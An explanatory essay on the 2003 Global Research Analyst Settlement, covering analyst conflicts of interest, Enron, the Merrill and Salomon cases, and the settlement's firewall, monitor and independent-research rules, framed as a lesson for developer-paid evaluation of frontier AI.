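# Developer-Paid Evaluation of Frontier AI and the Lessons of the 2003 Analyst Settlement

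## How banks' stock research came to serve the companies it rated

In 2003, US regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with ten large investment banks over bias in the banks' stock research. The regulators alleged that from about mid-1999 to mid-2001, all ten had let their bankers, who sold services to companies, gain improper influence over their analysts, who rated the same companies' shares for investors. The banks neither admitted nor denied this. They agreed to pay roughly $1.4 billion in total and to separate their banking and research departments, according to the joint announcement, *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (SEC, 2003). Two more banks joined in 2004.

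In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests an AI model or reviews its developer's safety claims for users, insurers and governments who cannot look inside the company themselves. The same question about honesty arises because the developer often chooses and pays the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

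### Who wrote the research and who paid for it

A company that wants to raise money from the public hires an investment bank to price its shares or bonds and sell them to investors, a service called underwriting. The company is called the issuer, and its first sale of shares to the public is an initial public offering, or IPO. Investment banks also advise on mergers and acquisitions. Around 2000, underwriting and this advice brought in much, and often most, of the profit at the firms that offered them.

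The same firms ran brokerages, which trade shares for customers, and the brokerages employed analysts. An analyst usually followed one industry, talked to its managers, forecast earnings and published reports that rated companies' stocks as some version of buy, hold or sell, often with a target price. This work is called sell-side research. Buy-side analysts do similar work for the funds that employ them, and a few independent firms sell research by subscription. Full sell-side reports went mainly to the firm's own customers. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, explains that the ratings and target prices reached many more people through the internet and financial television.

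Most customers did not pay for research reports directly. Instead, the firm hoped they would place their trades through it and pay commission. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, observe that institutional customers usually took one firm's ideas and traded through whichever firm offered the best price. Commissions did tend to follow useful research over a quarter or a year, but nobody could say precisely how much trading a given analyst had brought in.

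Banking fees, by contrast, came in large sums from named clients, and analysts could point to the deals they had helped win. In the 1980s and 1990s banks also drew analysts into the deals themselves. Previously, the bankers' own staff had examined a company before its IPO, and an analyst began covering the stock only afterwards. By the 1990s analysts commonly helped examine the company and market its shares. Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a May 2003 hearing that analysts generated no profits of their own, so banking revenue had to help pay them (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, *The Impact of the Global Settlement*, 2004).

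So the issuer paid for the research indirectly, because part of the fee it paid for underwriting supported the analyst who rated its shares. An arrangement is called issuer-pays when the party being judged pays, directly or through other business, for a judgement that others rely on.

Credit ratings are a more open version. A rating agency gives a borrower a letter grade for the likelihood that it will repay its debts. Until the late 1960s the agencies sold their grades to investors. Photocopiers spoiled that business, and from about 1970 the agencies charged the issuer, typically 0.02 or 0.03 percent of a simple deal, which comes to $100,000 or $150,000 on a $500 million bond. The issuer here buys the judgement itself, and knows that it is buying it. Whether this did much harm was an open question in 2002. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' staff doubted it, because only three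 agencies had the official recognition that mattered, and more than 150 federal and state laws and regulations referred to their grades. An issuer that disliked its grade had almost nowhere else to go, and the agencies had little need to please it. (The staff wrote this before the mortgage-bond failures of 2007 and 2008.)

The law requires a public company to have an outside accountant audit its books, and the company pays for the audit. Accounting firms also sell their audit clients consulting on tax, computer systems or deal structures. Clients regard the audit as an unavoidable expense but choose to buy consulting, and the firms earned better margins on it. Because management decides who gets the consulting work, an auditor who hopes for more of it has a reason to be agreeable about the accounts. Auditors also sometimes end up auditing arrangements that their own firm's consultants designed.

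### Enron

All three kinds of paid judgement failed together over Enron, a Houston energy-trading company that filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest US company to do so. Investigators later alleged that it had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs traced 15 sell-side analysts' ratings of Enron through the autumn of 2001.

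| Date in 2001 | News | Analysts (of 15) at "buy" or "strong buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | None in particular; the shares had fallen most of the year | 13 |
| 17 October | $1 billion charge to earnings the day before; press reports on Fastow's partnerships | 15 |
| 24 October | Fastow resigns | 12 |
| 31 October | Enron announces a formal SEC investigation | 10 |
| 8 November | Enron says it will restate more than four years of accounts | 10 |
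| 28 November | Credit ratings fall to junk; a rescue merger collapses | 4 |
| 2 December | Bankruptcy | 1 |

The number of buy ratings on Enron rose between August and mid-October while its share price fell. The shares dropped from $84 on the first trading day of the year to $13.90 on 31 October and $8.41 on 8 November, and the same ten analysts still rated them a buy. Richard Gross of Lehman Brothers wrote on 24 October that Enron had given an "inadequate defense of its balance sheet" but kept his "strong buy" rating, CNNMoney (2002) reported.

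Enron had lied to the analysts, as they said in their defence, and to everyone else, but other people read the same public filings and concluded that the shares were overpriced. Off Wall Street, an independent research firm, told its clients in May 2001 that the shares were worth about $30 when they were trading near $60, and it pointed to the dealings with Fastow's entities. Six of eight independent investment newsletters recommended selling before November. The fund manager James Chanos had been betting against the stock since November 2000. These examples call for some caution, because people look for sceptics after a collapse, and Chanos stood to profit from a fall. Still, the warning signs could evidently be found, and two of the analysts, from Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Smith Barney, had met Chanos early in 2001 and heard his case.

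The credit raters did no better. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all rated Enron's debt a safe investment until 28 November, four days before the bankruptcy. An exemption from an SEC disclosure rule let them see confidential figures that stock analysts could not, which made things worse. *Rating the Raters*, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' statement for its March 2002 hearing, reports that one stock analyst had cited the raters' confidence and inside access to support his own buy rating. But the raters had accepted Enron's refusal to disclose its trading profits separately, and had never threatened to withdraw a rating over it.

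The staff blamed this on a lack of diligence, since they thought the raters were largely free of the analysts' conflict of interest. If they were right, Enron is evidence against blaming the whole episode on who paid whom, because the raters had much less reason to flatter the company than the analysts did, yet made much the same mistake within weeks of them.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms. In 2000 it earned $52 million from Enron, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had helped structure some of the transactions that kept losses off Enron's books. It then approved accounts that included those transactions, even though its partners privately called some of Enron's business "form over substance transactions" and told Enron's directors that the accounting was high-risk. The Senate staff found it hard to see how consulting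 fees of that size would not create a serious conflict of interest. That is a reasonable inference about Andersen's motive, though the fees alone do not prove it.

### Blodget, Grubman and where the settlement came from

Most of the evidence behind the settlement came from outside the Enron case. Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York State, investigated Merrill Lynch's internet analysts for ten months and published the results in April 2002. He had begun in the middle of 2001, months before the bad news about Enron.

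Henry Blodget was Merrill's lead internet analyst. His group rated InfoSpace a long-term buy but called it a "piece of junk" in internal e-mails. An analyst wrote that there was nothing interesting about GoTo.com except the banking fees. The group's short-term ratings in these cases never went below neutral. Frustrated by negotiations with the bankers over a single rating, Blodget once threatened to start rating stocks as his group really saw them, whatever the effect on the bank's other business, implying that the group was not already doing so.

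In autumn 2000, Merrill's head of research asked analysts how they had contributed to banking deals, including how much their coverage had helped win them. Blodget listed 52 transactions worth $115 million to the bank. His guaranteed minimum cash bonus then rose from $3 million to $12 million. Merrill settled with Spitzer in May 2002 for $100 million and promised to reform its research department.

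Jack Grubman covered telecommunications for Salomon Smith Barney, Citigroup's investment bank. In November 1999 he raised his rating of AT&T, a company he had long been unenthusiastic about, to a buy. Within months AT&T made Salomon one of the lead underwriters for the shares of its wireless business. Grubman said of this sort of overlap, "What used to be a conflict is now a synergy," a remark that Shelby read out at the 2003 hearing. The regulators accused Salomon of publishing fraudulent research and of "spinning", which means giving company executives shares in popular IPOs that were likely to jump in price, to attract their companies' banking business. Citigroup's share of the settlement was $400 million, the largest of any bank. At the same hearing Senator Paul Sarbanes read from a press account in which senior managers ignored retail brokers' complaints that reports on telecom and internet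 companies were misleading their customers.

The settlement grew mainly out of internet and telecom research, and Enron does not appear in the regulators' announcement of it. Enron's effect was political, turning a complaint about dot-com stocks into a national scandal about everyone who was supposed to be watching companies. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) called perhaps the most far-reaching change to securities law since the 1930s. The Act created a new board to oversee auditors, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the SEC to ensure that rules on analysts' conflicts of interest were in place.

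### How the pressure reached the analyst

Banks influenced their analysts mainly through ordinary pay, not bribes. A bonus could make up more than three quarters of what an analyst earned, and Gross of Lehman told the Senate staff that his depended partly on the trading commissions in his sector and partly on the help he gave the bankers. Michaely and Womack put the bonuses of analysts who helped to attract underwriting at two to four times those of analysts who did not. Banks also based pay on a yearly magazine poll in which more than 750 money managers and institutions ranked analysts. The poll gave analysts a reason to give good advice, since a reputation for bad advice lost them votes. But only two of its four criteria, stock picking and earnings estimates, concerned accuracy, while the other two were written reports and overall service.

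A second source of influence was the decision about which companies to cover. Young companies badly wanted coverage because investors didn't know them, and about 75 percent of executives in two surveys of companies going public called the research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in their choice of underwriter. One Merrill banker urged an analyst to "aggressively link coverage with banking". The regulators also alleged that five of the ten banks had made undisclosed payments for research, and that two had received them. According to Shelby, companies going public had asked for such payments so that more than one firm would appear interested in them.

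Analysts then joined their banks' pitches to win companies' business. Blodget expected his group to spend at least half of its time on banking matters. An analyst who attends a pitch more or less tells the company that he will write about it favorably, even if nobody mentions a rating.

Companies could also withdraw their business or threaten to. According to an internal Merrill memorandum that Senate investigators obtained, Enron pressed the bank for a better rating in 1998 by threatening to withhold banking work. The analyst who had rated Enron left soon afterwards, and his replacement immediately raised the stock to a buy. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2002) concluded that Enron's officials had apparently used the company's business this way more generally. Four analysts who covered Enron denied in testimony that any of this had affected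 them. Some banks avoided criticizing clients even without a threat. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, set out a policy of making no negative or controversial comments about clients.

Companies could also influence reports while they were still drafts. In 2001 the SEC surveyed nine investment banks and found that analysts at six of them told companies about rating changes before investors heard about them. In a memo, J.P. Morgan's head of European equity research required analysts to make the changes a company asked for unless they could argue against them. One company accepted its rating from Merrill on the condition that its main competitor be downgraded to a similar one, and Merrill downgraded the competitor.

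Companies could also influence analysts without paying a fee, because analysts depend on managers to return calls and answer questions. Thomas Bowman, who headed the analysts' professional association, testified that companies ignored critical analysts on conference calls, and that this damaged their work as well as their standing because they then knew less than their competitors. An SEC rule of 2000 forbade companies to give material news only to chosen analysts, but companies could still favour them with less important information. In one survey, which a law professor cited to Congress, 61 percent of analysts said they had experienced retaliation for negative research, such as a threat of dismissal or a pay cut.

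Many banks already had a wall between research and banking, but it was meant to keep bankers' confidential knowledge from reaching analysts, who might have used it illegally. It did very little to stop bankers from influencing analysts, and at times it silenced them. Gross said that he could not reconsider his Enron rating in late October 2001 because Lehman was advising Dynegy, which planned to rescue Enron, and had brought him "over the wall" to help. His rating remained "strong buy" until 7 December, five days after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

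### When shading a report pays

The bank's side of this comes down to a short calculation. Let *p* be the amount by which a kinder report raises the chance of winning a piece of banking work (a mandate), *F* the fee for that work, *q* the chance that somebody exposes the shading, and *L* what exposure would cost the bank. Shading pays when

*p* × *F* > *q* × *L*

Suppose a bank's analyst privately thinks a company's shares deserve a hold rating, and the company plans an offering that will earn its underwriter $7 million. The bank has a 30 percent chance of winning the business if it publishes a hold and a 50 percent chance if it publishes a buy. The increase in its chances, *p*, is therefore 0.2, and the buy rating is worth 0.2 × $7 million, or $1.4 million. If there is a 5 percent chance that the truth comes out and costs the bank $20 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, the expected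 cost is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. The bank therefore expects to gain $400,000 by publishing the buy. The hold would be more profitable if the chance of exposure were above 7 percent, or if the cost of exposure were above $28 million.

The bank's calculation includes what investors lose by believing the report only to the extent that they can find out and make the bank pay for it. The chance of that, *q*, was small even without any cunning on the bank's part. A rating is an opinion about the future, and prices move for many reasons, so a dishonest "buy" rating that proves wrong looks exactly like an honest mistake. Investigators needed subpoenas and careless e-mails to show that the ratings were dishonest.

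As for *L*, Shelby compared Citigroup's $400 million penalty with the bank's $10.5 billion in investment banking revenue from 1999 to 2001. The penalty was less than 4 percent of that revenue. Most of the revenue presumably did not depend on slanted research, so the ratio exaggerates how profitable shading was, but Shelby's worry that banks would treat the penalty as a cost of doing business is understandable.

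The same formula applies to the other issuer-pays arrangements, with different numbers. For a credit rater in 2002, both *p* and *F* were small on any one bond, if the Senate staff were right that issuers could not take their business elsewhere. Andersen stood to lose up to $52 million a year in fees from Enron, more than half of it for work that Enron could have moved to another firm at any time.

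### How large the bias was

Overall, sell-side ratings were too optimistic to be credible. In 2001, about two thirds were buys, about a third were holds and fewer than 2 percent were sells. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell from about 1,500 to about 1,100 between January 2000 and January 2002, but the average recommendation on those companies stayed at buy throughout.

This shows that analysts were optimistic, but not that banking made them so. They might simply be hopeful, or might avoid sell ratings because customers who don't own a stock have no use for them. To isolate the effect of banking, Michaely and Womack compared analysts at the bank that had led a company's IPO with analysts at other firms. They took 391 US companies that each raised at least $5 million by going public in 1990 or 1991, and found 214 buy recommendations issued in the year after the IPOs. Of these, 112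 came from the lead banks and 102 from other firms. They then computed each stock's excess return, which is its compounded return minus that of an index of similarly sized companies.

| Average excess return | Buy from the lead underwriter | Buy from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

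The first row suggests that underwriters were trying to support share prices, since they tended to recommend their companies after the price had slipped, while other firms recommended stocks that were already doing well. The second row suggests that investors partly saw through this, although the gap there is only marginally significant. Most importantly, the third row shows that after a year the underwriters' picks had done 18.4 percentage points worse than the other firms' picks, or 15.5 points worse after adjustment for company size, industry and timing, so investors had not discounted the underwriters' advice nearly enough.

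Michaely and Womack compared each bank with itself, in case some banks had worse analysts than others. At 12 of the 14 large brokers, the bank's buy recommendations on other banks' IPOs did better than those on its own IPOs. If there were no real difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 150 tries.

Michaely and Womack could also dismiss the theory most flattering to underwriters, that they know their companies better and so give better advice. If that were true, underwriters' recommendations should have moved prices more than other analysts' and performed better afterwards, but they did neither. An earlier study by Dugar and Nathan, which Michaely and Womack cite, offers some contrary evidence on a related question. It found that analysts with banking ties were more optimistic but forecast earnings about as accurately as the rest.

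The comparison may well understate the problem, because the "other firms" had conflicts of interest too. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, point out that a bank may hope to win a company's future business, including merger advice and restructuring as well as underwriting. An analyst at a rival bank in 1991 could have been trying to win business from the same company.

It is harder to tell whether the analysts knew they were biased. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and that bank's analyst will then be honestly too optimistic. Or the analyst may grow attached to a company he helped bring to market. Either explanation fits most of the numbers, including the 12 out of 14. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals to choose between deliberate conflict of interest and honest selection. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict, including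 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had no obvious reason to say so. But this was a small opinion poll, and press coverage may have influenced the answers.

*Conflict or Credibility*, a legal paper, argues that conflicted research did some good, because securities law made it risky for a company to say hopeful things about itself in an offering, and a favourable report from its own underwriter was a believable way to pass on good inside news. The promise of support also committed the bank to seek a higher price for the shares than it would otherwise have liked. That higher price benefits the issuer. If the reports did pass on good inside news, investors who followed them should have earned good returns, but in the 1990–91 sample they trailed the market over the following year.

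The e-mails, unlike the returns, show that at least some of the bias at Merrill was deliberate, because analysts privately called stocks junk while publicly rating them a buy. Where an analyst did believe in the company, honest selection may explain the bias: the company hired the bank that already liked it best. Keeping bankers away from analysts would not prevent this, because the company could still choose its bank that way.

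## What the 2003 settlement ordered

On 28 April 2003 the SEC filed a complaint against each of the ten banks, along with a proposed court judgment that the bank had already accepted to settle the case. Judge William Pauley of the federal court in Manhattan approved the judgments on 31 October with modest changes, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2003). Each judgment came with a list of rules for the bank, called Addendum A. The Alabama Securities Commission's *Addendum A* is the full text for Citigroup, and the State of Maine's *Addendum A* is the nearly identical text for Bear Stearns.

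Part I of Addendum A separates research from investment banking. Part II requires disclosures and a review by an outsider, the Independent Monitor. Part III made each bank buy research from other firms and give it to its own customers. (Citigroup's version has a fourth part, on its payments for investor education.)

Part I could rely on separating research from investment banking because they were two departments of the same bank. Separation couldn't work for the Monitor or the outside research, because the bank would pay for both and had reasons to hope that both would be lenient. Addendum A still required the bank to pay, but removed most of a customer's other powers, such as choosing freely whom to hire and when to dismiss them.

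### The payments

The SEC's announcement in April 2003 set out what each bank would pay, in millions of dollars.

| Bank | Penalty | Disgorgement | Independent research | Investor education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup (Salomon Smith Barney) | 150 | 150 | 75 | 25 | 400 |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | 75 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Merrill Lynch | 100 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Morgan Stanley | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 125 |
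| Goldman Sachs | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Bear Stearns | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| J.P. Morgan | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Lehman Brothers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| UBS Warburg | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Piper Jaffray | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| Total | 487.5 | 387.5 | 432.5 | 80 | 1,387.5 |

Disgorgement is the surrender of money made through wrongdoing. Merrill's $100 million was the penalty it had agreed with the states in 2002. The other nine banks owed $775 million in penalties and disgorgement, half of it to the states and half to funds for the banks' own customers. A national fund received $52.5 million of the education money, and state regulators received $27.5 million.

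Grubman paid another $15 million and Blodget $4 million, and the regulators permanently barred both men from the industry. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined the settlement on 26 August 2004, according to the SEC's *Spotlight on The Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The SEC puts Deutsche Bank's judgment at $87.5 million, including $25 million for independent research.

The customer funds covered a narrow group. Under the SEC's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Lehman Brothers Inc*, as proposed in April 2003, investors qualified only if they had bought the shares in question through Lehman and lost money on them overall. Someone who heard Lehman's rating on television but bought through another broker would get nothing.

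The banks could not deduct the penalties from their taxes or recover them from insurers. William Donaldson, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that the agency had never imposed such terms before (Donaldson (2003), in *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*). If a $100 million penalty had been deductible, it would have cost a profitable bank only $65 million at the 35 percent corporate tax rate of the time. But the ban covered only the penalties, about 35 percent of the settlement total, and the SEC left the tax treatment of the rest to existing law.

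The proposed judgments sent the customer funds to court accounts that an affiliate of J.P. Morgan, one of the defendants, managed for a fee. Judge Pauley noticed this conflict of interest, and the parties moved the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

### Keeping bankers away from analysts

Addendum A defines "Research" as everyone who mainly prepares or publishes research reports, the people who work for them, and their supervisors, up to the department's management. It defines "Investment Banking" the same way, so a bank could not get around the rules by having a banker's boss or assistant act in the banker's place. Part I lists twelve rules.

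| Clause of Part I | What it ordered | Influence it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting lines | Research does not report to or through banking | Bankers giving analysts orders |
| 2. Legal and compliance | Research has its own dedicated staff | Analysts depending on the bankers' advisers |
| 3. Budget | Senior management sets it without the bankers | Bankers rewarding or starving the research department |
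| 4. Physical separation | The departments work in separate spaces | Casual pressure and overheard deals |
| 5. Pay | No link to banking revenue, and a partial link to measured accuracy | Bonuses for winning deals |
| 6. Evaluations | Bankers have no say | Bad reviews for uncooperative analysts |
| 7. Coverage | Bankers have no say over individual companies | Coverage as a reward for hiring the bank |
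| 8. End of coverage | A final report gives the reasons | Dropping a company quietly instead of downgrading it |
| 9. Soliciting business | Analysts do not join pitches | Implied promises of a good rating |
| 10. Firewall | No contact outside a list of exceptions | Private requests and complaints about ratings |
| 11. Marketing | Analysts do not join roadshows, and bankers cannot tell them to sell a deal | Analysts promoting the bank's own offerings |
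| 12. Oversight | A committee without bankers reviews ratings | Unjustified upgrades and stale ratings |

The head of research could still report to someone who also oversaw the head of banking, as long as that person had no direct responsibility for banking. The State of Maine's *Addendum A* for Thomas Weisel, a much smaller bank, also allows the head of research to report to the head of the firm. A shared superior was probably unavoidable, since somebody has to run the whole company, but that person also wants the banking side to do well.

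Analysts could face pressure from the top of their own bank. According to a State of Maine consent order, Grubman repeatedly discussed his review of AT&T with Sanford Weill, Citigroup's co-chief executive and a member of AT&T's board, before he raised his rating. Part II of Addendum A partly covers such cases. It requires policies that stop anyone at the bank, banker or not, from trying to influence research to win or keep banking business, and requires employees to report any attempt immediately. But the rule depends on the motive. Grubman wrote to a friend that Weill had wanted the support of AT&T's chief executive in a fight on Citigroup's own board. If that was true, Weill was not trying to win banking business, and the rule might not have applied.

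#### Pay and budgets

Stock exchange and brokerage industry rules of May 2002 had already forbidden banks to tie an analyst's pay to specific banking deals. Addendum A also forbade basing it, directly or indirectly, on banking revenue. Bankers could have no input into analysts' pay. Research managers and senior management had to write down the criteria in advance and document each pay decision. A committee of the parent company's board, or a similar group with no management duties, had to review the process every year.

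Pay could still depend on the results of the whole firm, including banking, but any one deal then had very little effect on it. According to the State of Maine, Salomon earned a little over $6.6 billion from investment banking in 1999 and 2000 combined, slightly more than a fifth of its revenue. Its total revenue was therefore about $15 billion a year. The $63 million it earned as a lead underwriter of AT&T's wireless business was about 0.4 percent of a year's revenue. An analyst with a $1 million bonus that moved in line with the firm's revenue would have gained about $4,000 from the deal.

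A "significant portion" of lead analysts' pay had to depend on the measurable quality and accuracy of their research. The bank could measure accuracy by comparing its analysts' ratings, price targets and forecasts with how the companies and their shares performed, with other firms' predictions, and with market indexes. It could measure quality by the opinions of customers and its own sales staff, or by rankings in outside surveys. Other permitted factors included the analyst's seniority and productivity, customers' interest in the industry the analyst covered, and what rival employers were paying.

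This gave analysts a financial reason to be right, which Part I's prohibitions alone could not do. But Addendum A doesn't define how large "a significant portion" is, and it allows the comparison with actual results without requiring it. Sales staff are also odd judges of quality because they earn money when customers trade, so analysts could still feel pressure from the sales desk even if they no longer worried about the bankers.

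The budget rule had the same exception as the pay rule. Senior management had to ignore specific banking revenue when it decided what to spend on research, but it could consider the revenue of the whole firm, so banking profits could still support the research department. Bankers no longer had a say in the research budget, and the parent company's audit committee, or a comparable independent group, had to review the budgeting process every year.

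#### Coverage and pitches

The coverage rule had a larger gap. Bankers could not take part in decisions about whether to cover an individual company, and nobody making such a decision could consider the fees the company might bring in. But the rule did not apply to decisions about whole categories of companies, and Addendum A gives "all issuers underwritten by the firm" as an example of a category. A bank could therefore have a policy of covering every company it took public. A young company could still get coverage by hiring such a bank, although it could no longer properly bargain for a particular rating.

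When a bank stopped covering a company, it had to publish a final report comparable to its earlier ones, announce that it was stopping, and explain why. The final report could be less detailed if the analyst had left. Without this rule, a bank that had lost confidence in a client's shares could stop covering them without saying so, leaving customers with an old "buy" recommendation.

The oversight committee dealt with the related problem of ratings left in place too long. It had to review rating changes in advance where practicable and periodically consider whether existing ratings should change. Its members came from research management and possibly from other areas outside banking. An analyst's colleagues would therefore at least have to ask why a stock was still rated a buy after its price had collapsed, which they evidently had not done with Enron.

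The ban on pitching took away valuable help that analysts had given bankers. When AT&T chose underwriters for its wireless business, its views of each bank's telecommunications analysts counted for 55 percent of the bank's score. In its pitch book, Salomon described Grubman's favourable views and promised that he would help market the deal. Addendum A barred analysts from attending such pitches, contacting companies to solicit banking business, or joining a roadshow, the tour on which a company's managers and bankers present an offering to investors.

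But Addendum A bound only the banks. AT&T could still have read every analyst's published research and given it 55 percent of the weight. An analyst who wanted to help the bankers could work this out without talking to anyone.

### What could still cross the firewall

Addendum A bans all contact between research and banking, with listed exceptions. Many of the important exceptions allow communication only through a research manager or with legal or compliance staff present. Donaldson explained that the exceptions would let analysts act as "gatekeepers" who could still use their knowledge of the industry to warn the bank against selling shares in a bad company.

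Bankers could ask analysts for their views on a proposed deal, a company that might do one, or market conditions. Analysts could answer, again with a chaperone. They could also bring up market conditions with bankers themselves, provided their comments were the kind they might make to an investing customer. Neither side could use these conversations to have analysts find specific deals for the bank.

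Analysts could also speak to the commitment committee, the group inside a bank that decides whether to go ahead with a deal. The bankers working on the deal could attend, but the analysts had to have a chance to speak without them. This is a sensible precaution, since it is hard to criticize a company in front of the colleague who found it.

Another exception let analysts help the bank check that an offering document gave investors enough information. They had to do this separately from the bankers and could pass on their findings only with a lawyer or compliance officer present. Once the bank had won a deal, analysts could advise the equity capital markets group, which set the price and structure of an offering, and pass on what they had heard from investors. The settlement also allowed large conferences, general company meetings, and any conversation unrelated to banking or research.

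The exceptions still let bankers learn which companies an analyst liked, and let analysts learn which companies the bankers were pursuing. A compliance officer in the room can stop a banker from asking for a better rating, but can't stop an analyst from guessing that the banker would welcome one. Shutting analysts out completely would have prevented this, but it would also have meant losing their warnings, which the regulators evidently considered more important.

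The SEC's 2004 *Addendum A* for Deutsche Bank set more detailed rules on what analysts could say about an offering to the bank's sales force and to investors. Analysts needed a reasonable basis for any view they expressed. For an audience of ten or more, the presentation had to be fair and balanced, legal or compliance staff had to attend, and the bank had to keep a written log. Analysts could not appear alongside the company's management or the bankers, though they could address the sales force with the equity capital markets group.

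### Disclosure and the analysts' records

Each bank had to warn on the first page of every research report that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered in its research reports". It also had to warn that it might therefore have a conflict of interest, and that investors should treat the report as only one factor in a decision. The warning had to be in type no smaller than the main text.

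Addendum A's general warning told readers about a conflict that many had not known about, but its wording was the same on every report, whether the company had just paid the bank $60 million or had never spoken to it. Merrill's 2002 agreement with Spitzer had required more informative disclosure, because Merrill had to state whether it had received, or was entitled to, compensation from the particular company in the past year. Addendum A left other disclosure rules in force, so the warning added to whatever they required.

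Publishing analysts' records was potentially more useful. Within 90 days of the end of each quarter, the bank had to post a downloadable list on its website giving each company, the analyst's name, the date, the rating, the price target and the earnings forecasts. Donaldson expected private services to turn the lists into report cards, so that customers could shop around for good research.

With hundreds of ratings to compare, an outsider can check whether a bank's recommendations do worse when the company is a client, much as Michaely and Womack did. The lists should therefore raise *q* in the earlier formula, the chance that somebody exposes a slanted rating. The lists did not have to show which companies were clients, so an outsider would need to find that out elsewhere.

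Part II also forbade a bank to knowingly do indirectly what it could not do directly. For example, a bank could not have a friendly executive pass on the bankers' wishes. Parts I and II mostly covered the bank's own research on US companies and on foreign companies whose shares traded mainly in the United States. Addendum A's definition of a research report excluded general market commentary, as well as analysis that salespeople or traders wrote for customers, even if that analysis recommended a stock.

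### The Independent Monitor

Each bank had to hire an Independent Monitor to check whether its new policies were in place and working. The bank chose and paid the Monitor, but its choice had to be acceptable to the SEC's staff, the New York Stock Exchange, the brokerage industry's self-regulator NASD, the head of the association of state securities regulators, and the New York attorney general. Because the bank paid for its own review, this was an issuer-pays arrangement, and Addendum A has several rules to keep the review honest.

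The bank could not dismiss the Monitor without written approval from the SEC's staff. It had to pay reasonable and customary rates, which made it harder to use the fee as a reward or a punishment. It also had to hand over any documents the Monitor reasonably asked for, except legally privileged ones, and make its employees cooperate.

The Monitor could do no other professional work for the bank during the review or for three years afterwards. The ban also covered work for the bank's affiliates, and for its directors and officers acting in that role. It applied to the Monitor's firm and assistants too, unless the SEC's staff agreed otherwise in writing. A lenient Monitor therefore could not expect the kind of side work that Arthur Andersen had sold to Enron until at least three years after the review. The settlement did not bar candidates who had worked for the bank before the appointment,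 so a regulator who objected to a candidate's past ties to the bank had to reject the candidate.

The bank could comment on a draft of the Monitor's findings, but then had to adopt every recommendation except those it could show were unduly burdensome or impractical. For those, it could propose another way to reach the same goal. If the bank and the Monitor could not agree, the SEC's staff decided, so the bank did not have the final say even though it paid the Monitor.

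Judge Pauley asked whether the judgments could be final when they left so much to consultants and administrators not yet named. The SEC replied in its *Memorandum in Response to June 2, 2003 Order* (2003) that courts had long approved such arrangements. For example, the 1989 judgment against the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert provided for an independent consultant whose recommendations the bank generally had to adopt.

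The Monitor's main weakness was that the job ended so soon. Addendum A ordered only one review. It began 18 months after the judgment, around the end of April 2005 for the original ten banks, and the findings were due by the end of October 2005 unless the SEC's staff granted more time. The next formal check came five years after the judgment, when each bank itself had to certify that it had complied or describe where it had not. The Monitor's findings went to the bank and the regulators and were legally protected from disclosure, so investors could not use them to compare banks.

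### Outside research at the bank's expense

For five years, Part III required each bank to have contracts with at least three independent research firms at a time and to offer their work to its US customers, free of charge, as a second opinion. Some stocks might be covered by fewer than three of these firms, or by none.

A broker who suggested a trade had to tell the customer if independent research on the company was available. The trade confirmation and the customer's regular account statements listed the bank's own rating next to the independent ones. A customer who had bought a stock on the bank's advice might learn from the confirmation that an outside analyst rated it a sell, too late to affect that trade but in time to ask the broker about it before the next one. The rules on brokers' notices and trade confirmations applied to institutions with at least $10 million in investments only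 if the institutions asked.

If the bank stopped covering a company during the five years, it generally had to keep trying to provide outside research on that company for at least another 18 months. Without this rule, the bank could have stopped providing embarrassing outside research by ending its own coverage of the company.

#### The Independent Consultant

An Independent Consultant chose the research firms after consulting the bank, and had the final say. The Consultant had to be acceptable to the bank and to all five regulators who approved the Monitor, and the regulators also had to approve the Consultant's fee. The Consultant could not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterwards. Each year the Consultant reported to the regulators which firms he or she had chosen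 and what their research had cost.

The SEC (2003) announced that nine of the ten banks had a Consultant by 14 November 2003. Morgan Stanley did not have one yet. J.P. Morgan's was Laura Unger, a former SEC commissioner.

Under Addendum A, the bank was not liable for the Consultant's choices or for the content of the outside research. The Consultant was liable only for bad faith or wilful misconduct, and the bank had to cover any costs that arose from doing the job in good faith. A Consultant could therefore pick a blunt research firm without fear of being ruined by an investor's lawsuit, and the bank could not use its own legal risk as an excuse to supervise the research.

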